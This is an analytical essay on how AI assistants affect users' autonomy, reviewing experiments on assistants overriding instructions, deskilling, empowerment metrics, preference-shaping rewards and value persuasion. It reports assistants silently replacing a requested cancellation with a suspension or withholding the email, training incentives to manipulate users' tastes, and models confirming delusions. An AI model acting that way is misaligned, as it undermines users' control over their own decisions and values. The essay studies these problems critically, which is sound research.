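Care researchers often study autonomy by asking people how much they have. For a trial in nine Danish nursing homes, *Autonomy among physically frail older people in nursing home settings* (Andresen and Puggaard, 2008) uses six questions about how residents perceive their own self-determination. A resident could score well on these even if staff quietly did something other than what she asked. To measure effective control, researchers have to compare what a person asked for with what she got.

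Wei Yang made this comparison for AI assistants in *When History Overrides Intent*. In the main experiment, 360 American adults played an investor who had put $10,000 into a start-up and, with an assistant's help, written a letter recommending it to others. When the lead investor withdrew $6,000, every participant chose to pull out completely and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. Yang had scripted the assistant's replies. It wrote the requested letter for one group of 60 participants, while another 60 got a letter that only suspended the investment, with no mention of the change. Participants could send the letter, ask for changes or hold it back.

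Both groups had the final say, and almost equal numbers sent a letter (53 people who received the right one and 52 who received the substitute). But only 7 people in the substitution group got the letter corrected and sent a cancellation. The other 45 sent the suspension. On average, people in the substitution group did not think the assistant had questioned their decision any more than people in the other group did.

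The 45 did not necessarily all lose control. Afterwards, 34 of them said they wanted to suspend the investment, and 11 still wanted to cancel it. Yang asked only after they had sent the letter, so some of the 34 may have noticed the change and liked it, while others may have adjusted their wishes to fit what they had done. Of the 60 people whose assistant had complied, 26 also changed their minds, without any interference, and said at the end that they would rather suspend. The 11 who still wanted to cancel but had sent a different decision are the clearest evidence that a final yes or no can fail.

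The veto failed them because it only let them block the letter, and they needed to cancel the investment. Approving the letter would only suspend the investment, and holding the letter back would send nothing. Participants who asked for a letter announcing their exit received one, but those who asked only for a change of tone received the suspension again in tighter wording. Their control therefore depended on noticing the difference between suspending and cancelling, which the assistant hadn't mentioned, in a letter they had delegated to avoid writing it themselves.

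Yang also found this behaviour in real models. Six models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, each helped a founder think through taking a company public. The founder then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 replies included an email announcing that decision. In 36, the email announced a pause or a delay instead, and in 45 the model withheld the email. These rates come from a single scenario built to create a conflict with the earlier conversation, so they don't show how often users encounter this in everyday work.

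An assistant that objects openly leaves its user better informed, but it can also hinder her. Some participants in the investment experiment had an assistant that questioned the decision, or asked whether they wanted its view, before it drafted anything. Every letter they sent was a real cancellation, but only 47 to 61 per cent of them sent one, depending on the wording, compared with 88 per cent when the assistant complied. Yang recommends that assistants follow the current instruction, disclose any material departure from it outside the document, and get explicit approval. Interruptions are justified only when the stakes are high.

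### Skill after using AI

In the *lost skill* case, a user gladly delegates all her drafting to an assistant, feels in charge throughout, and after two years can't draft alone. If every draft says what she wanted, her effective control may be perfect, but she is no longer self-sufficient. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how likely this is.

The study closest to this case, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), examined doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can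 turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than lost skill could explain the drop. Patients may have differed, and the doctors were busier. Total examinations, including those with the software, rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with the software, doctors in the later period found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, below their unaided rate before it arrived. Unless the software made them worse even while they were using it, some other change probably contributed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill practised over thousands of examinations.

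Randomised experiments give firmer evidence, though about people who are still learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school over four mathematics sessions. Some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints prepared with teachers, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the hint-giving version by 127 per cent. All the students then took an exam without AI. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the hints did about as well as them. The experiment covered one school and a small part of the curriculum. The chatbot also often gave wrong answers, and current models would make far fewer mistakes.

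Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers a short coding task that required a Python library new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken without AI straight afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. The assisted group finished the task slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain concepts tended to score well, while those who had it write all the code scored poorly. But the programmers chose how to use it, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. The study also couldn't show whether the gap would last, or whether it would matter to someone who always had the assistant to hand.

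Together, these studies provide good evidence that people learn less when an assistant does the work for them. The evidence that experts lose skills they already have is much weaker. A writer who drafted well for twenty years before delegating to an assistant may be less at risk than a student who never learned to draft.

The experiments also suggest that developers can protect self-sufficiency without refusing to help, since the hint-giving chatbot produced the largest gains during practice and no measurable harm in the exam. An assistant can protect a user's self-sufficiency without overriding her if she has asked it to. *When History Overrides Intent* includes a public report from a programmer who told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because they wanted to learn. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant declined, and the programmer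 was delighted. Without the earlier instruction, the same refusal would have put the assistant's view of what was good for the programmer above the programmer's own.

### When the assistant changes or disappears

Being unable to manage without an assistant matters most when access to it ends. A user can lose access because she can't pay, a government blocks the assistant or its developer retires it. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it to paying users within days after many people complained. It removed the model again in February 2026. Researchers can lose access too. Yang could run a follow-up test on only five of the six models because the Gemini model was no longer accessible.

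In the spring of 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. Italian output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools that bypass such blocks. A later analysis of a larger group by the same researchers, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. So losing access didn't hurt everyone, at least when ChatGPT was a few months old and few people had built their work around it.

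People who lose an assistant can lose a substitute for their own skill, and they may also lose the history it has stored about them and what they have learned about getting good results from it. An update can take away some of this without warning if instructions that used to work stop working.

The user in the lost skill case might regain her skill by drafting one letter a week herself. Practice will not help the assisted decider do things that are physically impossible for her. She needs advance notice of changes, a second assistant that can take over, and her settings and history in a form she can transfer. Jang and colleagues similarly call for assistive technology built from interchangeable parts that users control, so that people can adapt their tools without starting again each time.

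### Measuring power in bits

Information theory offers a way to put numbers on some of this. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, defined an agent's *empowerment* as the greatest amount of information its actions could carry about what happens later. For a person in situation *s*:

E(*s*) = max over *p*(*a*) of I(*A*; *S′* | *s*)

Here *A* is her action or sequence of actions, *S′* is the state of the world at some later time, and *p*(*a*) is the probability that she picks action *a*. *I* is *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing her action reduces uncertainty about the later state. If nothing she does makes a difference, *I* is zero. The formula takes the maximum over all possible *p*(*a*), so it measures the influence she could have, whether or not she uses it.

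When each action leads to a definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the assisted decider can reach. Suppose that with her assistant she can carry out any of 8 plans for an afternoon. Her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Without the assistant she can only stay at home or go to her sister's, so her empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The difference of 2 bits measures how much she depends on the assistant. Each bit represents a factor of two, so losing the assistant would leave her with a quarter of her options.

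Effective control requires that outcomes depend on her decisions, and empowerment measures this dependence, which a count of options misses. If the assistant ignored her and picked one of the 8 plans at random, all 8 could still happen, but an observer who knew her instruction could not predict any better which one would. That route would therefore give her 0 bits of empowerment.

Different histories can produce the same dependence score. Suppose a writer could reach 4 outcomes alone when she first got an assistant and 8 with it, a gap of 1 bit. The gap grows to 2 bits if her skills fade until she can reach only 2 alone, but also if she keeps all her skills and a better assistant lets her reach 16. She has lost ability only in the first case. A developer could also reduce the gap by making the assistant less useful, so it makes more sense to track separately what a user can do alone and what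 she can do with help.

Empowerment also ignores what the outcomes are worth. A choice among eight brands of toothpaste scores as highly as a choice among eight places to live. The score depends on which outcomes the analyst counts as different and how far ahead she looks. The formula also doesn't require that a person get what she asked for. Suppose an assistant always sends a suspension letter when its user asks to cancel, and a cancellation letter when she asks to suspend. Her instruction still determines which letter goes out, so she scores a full bit, the same as with an honest assistant, though she could use that power only if she knew about the swap.

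Researchers have used the measure to design assistants despite these gaps. In *AvE*, Du and colleagues (2020) trained software to help people by increasing their empowerment, which avoids having to guess their goals. The approach suits cases where nobody knows yet what a person will want. But if she has asked an assistant to close an option and it keeps her options open, it makes the mistake in Yang's experiment, where the suspension letter left more possibilities open than the cancellation did.

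### Celestial navigation and GPS

Many people will reply that losing a skill is harmless if a tool does the job better. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who loses the ability to navigate by the stars but gains GPS. They don't think this person has lost any empowerment, though they use that word in a different sense from the formula. In their view, losing a skill disempowers someone only if she needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to her or act on her values.

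People can do without many skills. Few are worse off because they can't shoe a horse, and the independent living movement had good reasons to reject the idea that everyone should do everything for themselves. But Sharma and colleagues define a kind of disempowerment by outcomes rather than capacities, so a person whose outcomes are good today but who couldn't cope if her assistant vanished tomorrow doesn't count as disempowered until something goes wrong.

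GPS is also unusually safe to depend on. Its signal is free, nobody can cancel a sailor's access to it, and other satellite systems can replace it. A navigator can check her position against a chart, a radar screen or the coastline. Even so, the United States Naval Academy went back to teaching celestial navigation in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could jam or disable GPS. A ship needs only a few people who can navigate without it. A hospital could likewise make sure that some of its doctors regularly work without AI, but a person who uses an assistant alone at home has no colleagues to keep up the skill for her.

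The comparison fails most clearly where people need a skill in order to check the tool. A doctor who has become worse at spotting growths has also become worse at noticing the ones the software misses. Drafting is less clear-cut, since many good editors can't write novels, and someone who no longer drafts may still read carefully. The user in the lost skill case has lost only a chore if, after two years, she would still notice a letter that suspends what she asked to cancel. Otherwise, she has also lost some of her control.

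## Identity: whether choices and values remain the user's own

A user can check every letter her assistant drafts, keep all her skills, and still come to want different things because of the assistant. Autonomy in the sense of identity covers this possibility. The two parts of identity are *self-congruence*, whether an outcome fits her values and goals, and *self-construction*, how she came to have those values and goals.

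An outcome can be self-congruent, meaning that it fits a person's values, without that person choosing or doing anything. A vegetarian whose host happens to serve vegetable curry gets a dinner that fits her values. Self-congruence can be hard to judge because people have several values at once. Bennett and colleagues describe a study by Deterding in which a video-game player said he could not "decide voluntarily to leave" sessions with his regular team. Staying went against what he wanted that evening but probably fitted his longer-term commitment to the team.

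A text can also fail to fit its author's values without her realising. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examined how AI help distorted readers' impressions of writers and their views, using paragraphs of political opinion that 2,939 people wrote with and without help from one of three leading models. If a paragraph misleads readers about its author's views, it fails on self-congruence even if she approved every word.

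Self-construction is harder to define. One paper in the review by Bennett and colleagues describes an autonomous person as directed by considerations "not simply imposed externally upon one". The word "simply" leaves room for outside influence, since nobody invents their values from nothing. Technology can also help people form their values. Some papers in the review describe self-tracking tools that helped people with chronic illnesses reflect on their lives.

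An assistant can do well on self-congruence by changing what its user values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewarded it for satisfying her in the long run. Soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes them, and she ends up eating fast food without guilt. Her meals now fit what she wants, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she asked for help.

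### How approval can reward changing someone's mind

An example with invented numbers shows why training might produce this behaviour. Suppose a writer likes plain, closely argued prose, and rates each conversation with her assistant from 0 to 10. She gives a 6 to conversations in which the assistant writes this way, because such prose is hard to write well. The assistant could instead give her smooth, flattering prose. She rates the first such conversation 2, but it changes her taste, and she rates later ones 9.

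Over *T* conversations, serving her taste earns 6*T* points, and changing it earns 2 + 9(*T* − 1), or 9*T* − 7. Serving her taste earns more over two conversations (12 points to 11), but changing it earns more over three (20 to 18) and over ten (83 to 60). Training that maximises her total approval over three or more conversations would therefore favour changing her taste.

More generally, suppose serving her earns *a* each time, while changing her taste earns *c* at first and *b* afterwards. Changing it earns more when

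(*b* − *a*)(*T* − 1) > *a* − *c*

The left side grows with every conversation and the right side stays fixed, so if *b* is even slightly larger than *a*, the gain from changing her taste will eventually exceed the loss. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change. In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one, which scores −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each later one at +100. From the third step on, showing him the theories produces a higher total score than not showing them.

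The assistant doesn't need to plan any of this, because training can reinforce whatever behaviour happened to earn more approval. But the training has to connect what the assistant did in the first conversation with the ratings it got in later ones. A developer who trained only on ratings of single answers would remove this incentive, since flattering prose loses by four points the first time. Such training could still reward flattery that pleases someone immediately, and a system optimised only for the next click may keep showing clickbait even though this reduces users' trust later.

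The ratings also can't settle which taste should count. Suppose that after the change she would rate plain prose at only 3. The totals for ten conversations would then be:

| Taste used to judge all ten conversations | Assistant serves her original taste | Assistant changes her taste |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever taste she has at the time | 60 | 83 |
| Her original taste | 60 | 20 |
| Her changed taste | 30 | 90 |

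Judging by her original taste works in this example, but the same approach can trap people. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained to satisfy those initial preferences might encourage the patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a similar concern that personalised assistants could anchor users to their past values and slow changes in society's values. Someone who told her assistant at 19 that she cared most about earning money might still get career advice on that basis at 30.

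Judging an assistant's actions by the user's original preferences doesn't even rule out changing those preferences. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him hate being one. An assistant that served his ambition would push him into becoming someone who no longer had it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either risks rewarding unwanted influence or makes the assistant too cautious to be of much use. Their most careful proposal allows a policy only if every version of the person that could result would like it at least as much as no help. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is to leave him alone.

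The same numbers can result from influence that most people would welcome. If a literature teacher assigned Shakespeare, a pupil might rate the first play 2 and every later one 9. So a developer can't tell from the ratings alone whether an assistant is educating its users or corrupting them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that developers measure and govern how AI shapes people's preferences instead of treating them as fixed. That seems right, but developers would still need to know which changes to prevent.

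### Experiments on opinions and values

An assistant may shift people's values even if nobody has trained it to. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when your partner prefers to stay. Before advising on the second of three dilemmas, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the models to help participants think without recommending anything or advocating any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

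After each dilemma, participants completed part of a standard values questionnaire. Compared with the readers, people who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal values such as achievement, relative to social ones such as caring for others. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. It had almost vanished by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. How favourably people rated the model did not predict how much their values shifted.

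This is good evidence that a model can affect what people care about while they are making a decision, even when it doesn't take a side. It doesn't show that the models changed anyone's lasting values, though even a ten-minute shift could matter if someone accepts a job in that time. The experiment also had no group who talked the dilemma over with another person, so it's unclear how much of the effect is specific to AI.

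Deliberate persuasion seems to last longer. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. The participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. It argued for leniency on acts they had rated above 5 and for strictness on those below 5. Ratings it tried to lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98 on average, and were 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings it tried to raise went from 3.19 to 4.44, then to 4.67. Average ratings of acts discussed with a neutral chatbot barely moved.

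A weakness of the design is that the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings often drift towards the middle when people answer again, and here that drift would look like persuasion. The average rating stayed steady with the neutral chatbot, but this doesn't rule out drift, because upward and downward changes would cancel out. Teng and colleagues say their further analyses do rule it out, but choosing the direction of the chatbot's argument at random for each act would have been more convincing.

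They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because the participants rated the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. That is weak evidence, since a person can notice that a chatbot is trying to change her mind and still like it.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots can change how people reason about moral questions. They built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from overall well-being, and 124 people each discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of them. Afterwards, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rule-based thinking than the other group, while the other group scored 0.98 standard deviations higher on concern for overall well-being. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. In a second experiment,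 the shifts extended to how people evaluated public policies.

Lyu and colleagues interpret the lasting effect as "deep internalization". But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier conclusions. New dilemmas at the two-week follow-up would have shown whether participants had adopted a principle.

People can also absorb a view without having a conversation about it. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,004 people in which reading an AI summary above or among search results moved attitudes on public issues towards the summary's position. Summaries at the top of the page had a larger effect than those in the middle.

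The *steered writer* feels in charge and could still write alone, but an assistant's suggestions shift her opinions without her noticing. In the experiment closest to this case, which also started much of this research, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). About a third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model, which the researchers had set up to argue for one side.

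People who wrote with a one-sided assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of people whose assistant had praised social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. These effects are small, but the task took about six minutes.

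Most people didn't notice that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. Only 10 per cent of those who probably shared its view said so, compared with 30 per cent of those who probably disagreed. About a third of those who probably agreed and a fifth of the others thought that the assistant had influenced their argument. It also affected what people wrote when they spent four to six minutes on their posts, so laziness doesn't explain the whole effect. The survey came soon after the writing, so nobody knows whether the opinions lasted.

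*Reactive Writers* (2026), a later study of the same kind of tool, suggests how people can keep control of each sentence and still be steered. Writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already filtered which ideas they saw. Someone with mixed feelings about social media might sincerely accept four points in its favour and never think of the four against it. Telling her about the bias may not be enough to protect her. According to Rahman and colleagues, another study found that warnings did not reduce the influence of biased writing assistants.

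### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

Experiments show how assistants can affect people, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of such effects in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic to her values, or her actions are misaligned with her values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland. It might distort her value judgement by pressuring her into ranking economic needs above a forest she cares about. Or it might distort her action by misstating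 her position in a public comment she asked it to write.

The definition of disempowerment concerns outcomes, so losing a skill, such as celestial navigation, does not count in itself. A user who has forgotten how to write a comment may not be disempowered, but one who submits a comment that misrepresents her is, even if she could have written her own. The results are therefore little help in estimating how many users can no longer draft alone.

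A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They compared this to a doctor's control over a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about her own health. That control could harm the patient, but it doesn't if the doctor acts in what she considers her best interests. The researchers counted disempowerment as *actual* only when the conversation contained a sign of it, such as a user who regretted following Claude's advice or acted on a false belief that Claude had confirmed.

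A smaller Claude model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger Claude model then rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. On a test set, over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This makes the general pattern more credible, but a moderate case could still be rated severe.

The most common severe type was potential for reality distortion, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations. That rate is low, but it would mean about 76,000 conversations a day on a service with 100 million. In many of the worst cases, Claude emphatically confirmed users' beliefs that they were being persecuted or had a divine mission.

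About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. Some users repeatedly asked Claude whether their partner was manipulative or whether they themselves were in the wrong. Claude gave confident verdicts, which the users appeared to accept. Others sent romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them.

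Signs of actual disempowerment were rarer, with reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of conversations and action distortion in 0.018 per cent. Some users who had sent Claude's messages to partners or relatives regretted it at once and wrote things like "it wasn't me", which describes a failure of self-congruence.

The researchers detected no actual distortion of value judgements in this sample, but that doesn't show that it never happens. They saw each conversation in isolation, so they would have missed anyone who changed her mind over several months, or who regretted a decision and never told Claude. They would also have missed anyone influenced so completely that she saw nothing to complain about. If an assistant had talked Alice out of caring about her health, she would seem content in later conversations about what to order for lunch.

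The definition also leaves out how an assistant may have changed someone's values, covering only whether her judgements fit them. If the change went deep enough, her new judgements would fit her new values and so count as authentic. The study therefore provides more evidence about self-congruence than about self-construction. To study self-construction, researchers would need to measure people's values before they start using an assistant and again months later, and compare them with similar people who didn't use one.

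Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Across topics, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs up than average. Conversations with actual reality distortion also had an above-average share. The set also contained some apparent cases of actual distortion of value judgements or actions. These had a much lower share of thumbs up than average, probably because the signs of such distortion often included regret.

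These ratings fit the first step of the approval model, in which people reward an assistant for things that may be bad for them. They don't show that Claude's training had this effect. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. The researchers also tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. In 360 artificial conversations, choosing the answers it scored highest neither raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering answers by much, though the users' ratings might suggest a larger increase.

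### Teaching, persuading and manipulating

Parents, friends, novels and advertisements all change what people want, so it may seem unfair to object when an assistant does the same. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) describes the self as relational, meaning that people's preferences arise through their relationships and surroundings rather than existing beforehand. If that's right, asking an assistant to leave its users' "real" values untouched makes little sense, because users never had values free from outside influence.

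This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that all influence is bad. But people who accept that they need friends and teachers still object to con artists, so they must think that some kinds of influence are worse than others.

Users also have less to go on when judging an assistant's leanings than a friend's. Someone who knows that her accountant is cautious can allow for this when he advises against buying a house. Schiller and colleagues point out that an AI assistant, unlike a human one, has no position in life outside its role for the user. Jakesch and colleagues note that even developers may not know which opinions a model favours. A model also talks to millions of people. One friend's odd views might be balanced by another's, but the three models tested by Rahman and colleagues all moved people in much the same direction. This is mainly a worry about society, since each user may lose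 no more autonomy than she would by talking to an opinionated friend.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system appears to serve a user's wishes while shaping them to suit its own objectives, such as selling her something. A writer steered by her assistant gets the same slanted list of arguments whether its developer planned the slant or never noticed it. The developer's intention matters less to her than it does when deciding whom to blame, though many people would say that manipulation requires an intention to manipulate.

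Whether people notice an influence doesn't determine whether it is good or bad either. A child may pick up her mother's love of music without either of them noticing, and nobody has manipulated her. A more useful test is whether the influence would still work, and whether the person would still accept it, if they understood how it worked. A good argument usually passes this test, but flattery often fails it, because praise loses its force once a writer learns that she would have got it whatever she wrote.

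Perhaps an assistant may change people's minds as long as it does so by giving them reasons. The chatbots built by Lyu and colleagues mostly did this, discussing each dilemma and leaving the final judgement to the participant. But reasons can mislead when someone else has selected them, as they did in *Reactive Writers*. Lawyers select reasons too, but a jury knows which side each lawyer is on and hears from both. An assistant that gives only one side's reasons should at least say so.

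It also helps to ask whether the assistant argues for what it thinks is true or good. The chatbot used by Teng and colleagues would have told one person that promoting a relative was worse than she thought and told her neighbour that it was not so bad, because their initial ratings differed. A good teacher may explain a point differently to each pupil without changing her view of whether it's true. The literature teacher assigns Shakespeare because she thinks the plays are good, and would stop if she decided they weren't, whereas the assistant in the approval model produces flattering prose because it gets higher ratings, and would do so however bad the prose was.

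The user's approval is a less reliable test. Bob approves of conspiracy theories after the system has made him believe them, so his approval proves little. Requiring his approval beforehand would rule out too much, because many pupils would have refused to study Shakespeare. In his account of autonomy, Gerald Dworkin tries to improve on these tests by considering both whether a person endorses her desires on reflection and how she came to endorse them.

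On this basis, teaching makes someone better able to judge a question and to disagree with her teacher. Persuasion is arguing openly for one answer. Manipulation changes her mind through something irrelevant to the question, or through reasons selected without her knowledge. The categories overlap, since teachers also choose what to leave out, but most cases fit one of them. Alice's assistant manipulated her by soothing her worries without giving her any reason to think fast food had become safer. The steered writer's assistant had a manipulative effect, even if nobody intended it.

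The shift that Rahman and colleagues found is harder to classify. The models had instructions not to argue for anything, and nobody has shown that they hid relevant considerations. Some influence of this kind may be unavoidable in any conversation. Developers could still measure it and design the assistant to ask users what matters to them before it lists things to consider. Nobody has shown that asking first would prevent the shift, but it would give users a record of their priorities to compare with their decisions.

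## Which sense can be lost while the others remain

An assistant may shift a writer's opinions without changing her skill or her feeling of being in charge. If so, a developer could protect both and still fail to protect her values. This section examines whether a person can lose one sense of autonomy while keeping the others.

One sense is *separable* from the others if an assistant could realistically erode it while the others stay as they were for a particular task over a particular period. The definition says "realistically" because almost any combination of losses is imaginable, and a developer needs to know which ones an ordinary product could cause. Separable senses can still be related. People who lose their jobs often lose their homes later, but many people have only one of these problems.

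Material independence has two parts, effective control and self-sufficiency, so there are four things an assistant might erode.

### Six test cases

Five of the cases appeared earlier. In the *false setting*, a user trusts a fake slider that is supposed to reduce celebrity posts in her social media feed. In the *lost skill* case, a user who gladly delegated her letters can no longer draft one alone. The *silent agent* handles its user's meetings, messages and medication as she would have wanted, but without asking her, and she feels like a bystander. The *steered writer* doesn't notice that her assistant is shifting her opinions. The *assisted decider* makes all her decisions herself and relies on an assistant to carry them out.

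The sixth is the *full deferrer*, who prefers the assistant's judgement to her own on every matter, from what to eat to whether to marry. She has thought about this preference and endorses it.

| Case | Sense of control | Effective control | Self-sufficiency | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False setting | Kept | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Lost skill | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| Silent agent | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept |
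| Steered writer | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Assisted decider | Kept | Kept | Absent from the start | Kept |
| Full deferrer | Unclear | Unclear | Likely to fade | Disputed |

The full deferrer is the hardest to classify. She may feel in control because she chose to defer, or she may feel that she has no control. Deferring is her only decision, and it determines everything that follows, though she could reverse it. Philosophers disagree about whether a life run on someone else's judgement can be her own.

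Her case is extreme, but similar ones occur. Among the Claude users Sharma and colleagues studied, a small number called the assistant "Master" and asked its permission for routine decisions. The researchers count deference as disempowering only if it distorts someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They don't consider it harmful in itself, since children defer to their parents and some adults choose to defer to others.

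### Checking each loss

The argument that each sense can be lost separately uses four of the cases. According to the argument, the user loses only the sense of control in the silent agent case, only effective control in the false setting case, only self-sufficiency in the lost skill case, and only identity in the steered writer case. If that is right, an assistant could respect a user's autonomy in three senses and violate it in the fourth. Each of these claims would fail if the assistant also damaged something that the table marks as "kept".

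YouTube's autoplay feature, which starts another video when one ends, is a crude version of the silent agent. Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues (2021), in *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, asked 120 American users to name three things about the mobile app that made them feel most in control of their time and three that made them feel least in control. Autoplay came up 32 times, and in 87 per cent of those mentions users said it reduced their control. One user found it weird for an app to "start acting before I've told it to do anything". Users can turn autoplay off, but evidently that doesn't guarantee that they feel in control. The comparison is imperfect because autoplay often plays videos that people don't want, whereas the silent agent does only what its user would have chosen.

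An assistant can take the initiative without having this effect. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) tested one that made unprompted observations, such as that 70 per cent of a user's feed was about food, and then offered alternatives. It changed nothing until the user clicked. Its users' sense of control did not differ significantly from that of people using a version that didn't take the initiative. This doesn't prove that the two versions felt the same, but together with the YouTube survey, it suggests that people mind an assistant acting unasked more than one speaking unasked.

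The silent agent's user keeps effective control only if she finds out about each action while she can still reverse it. She can move a meeting back, but she can't take back a condolence message once it has been read. Her identity is mostly safe, because the outcomes fit her values. But people find out what they value partly by making choices. Sharma and colleagues argue that people must discover their values for themselves, so an assistant that substitutes its own value judgements, "however well-intentioned", risks disempowering them. This worry hardly applies to reordering medication, but it would apply to an agent that chose which friends its user saw.

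The false setting doesn't reduce the user's self-sufficiency, since she can still scroll past celebrities herself, but it can affect her identity. If she wants fewer celebrity posts and keeps getting them, her feed doesn't fit her preferences, so she loses self-congruence as well as control. Suppose instead that the platform already shows very few celebrity posts. Her feed then suits her and she credits the slider, but the feed would look the same at any setting. She has lost only effective control, which does little harm until she changes her mind. The more harmful versions of the false setting tend to take away something else too.

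An experiment with an AI assistant supports the same conclusion. In *When History Overrides Intent*, the participants whose assistant replaced their cancellation letter with a suspension letter lost control, and their wishes changed too. At the end, 42 of the 60 said they preferred to suspend the investment, compared with 26 of the 60 whose assistant had complied. An assistant that overrides a decision can apparently change what people want, at least when it replaces their choice with a specific alternative.

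In the lost skill case, the user keeps effective control as long as she can tell whether a letter says what she meant. Whether her identity stays intact depends on what she used to write. Delegating invoices and appointment letters affects it very little, but people also write to work out what they think. *Reactive Writers* starts from a standard model in which a writer first searches her memory for ideas. It found that people writing with an AI assistant often turned to its suggestions before finishing this search. A user who delegated all her opinion pieces might get out of the habit of forming opinions. So the claim that she loses only self-sufficiency is convincing for routine letters but doubtful for essays.

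The steered writer's effective control is harder to assess. *Reactive Writers* combined 19 interviews with logs from 1,291 writing sessions. When the assistant's suggestions raised a topic, that topic was more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text writers had accepted directly. Some writers apparently picked up an idea and put it into their own words. They felt fully in control because they could always edit the text, but they didn't control which ideas the assistant gave them to consider.

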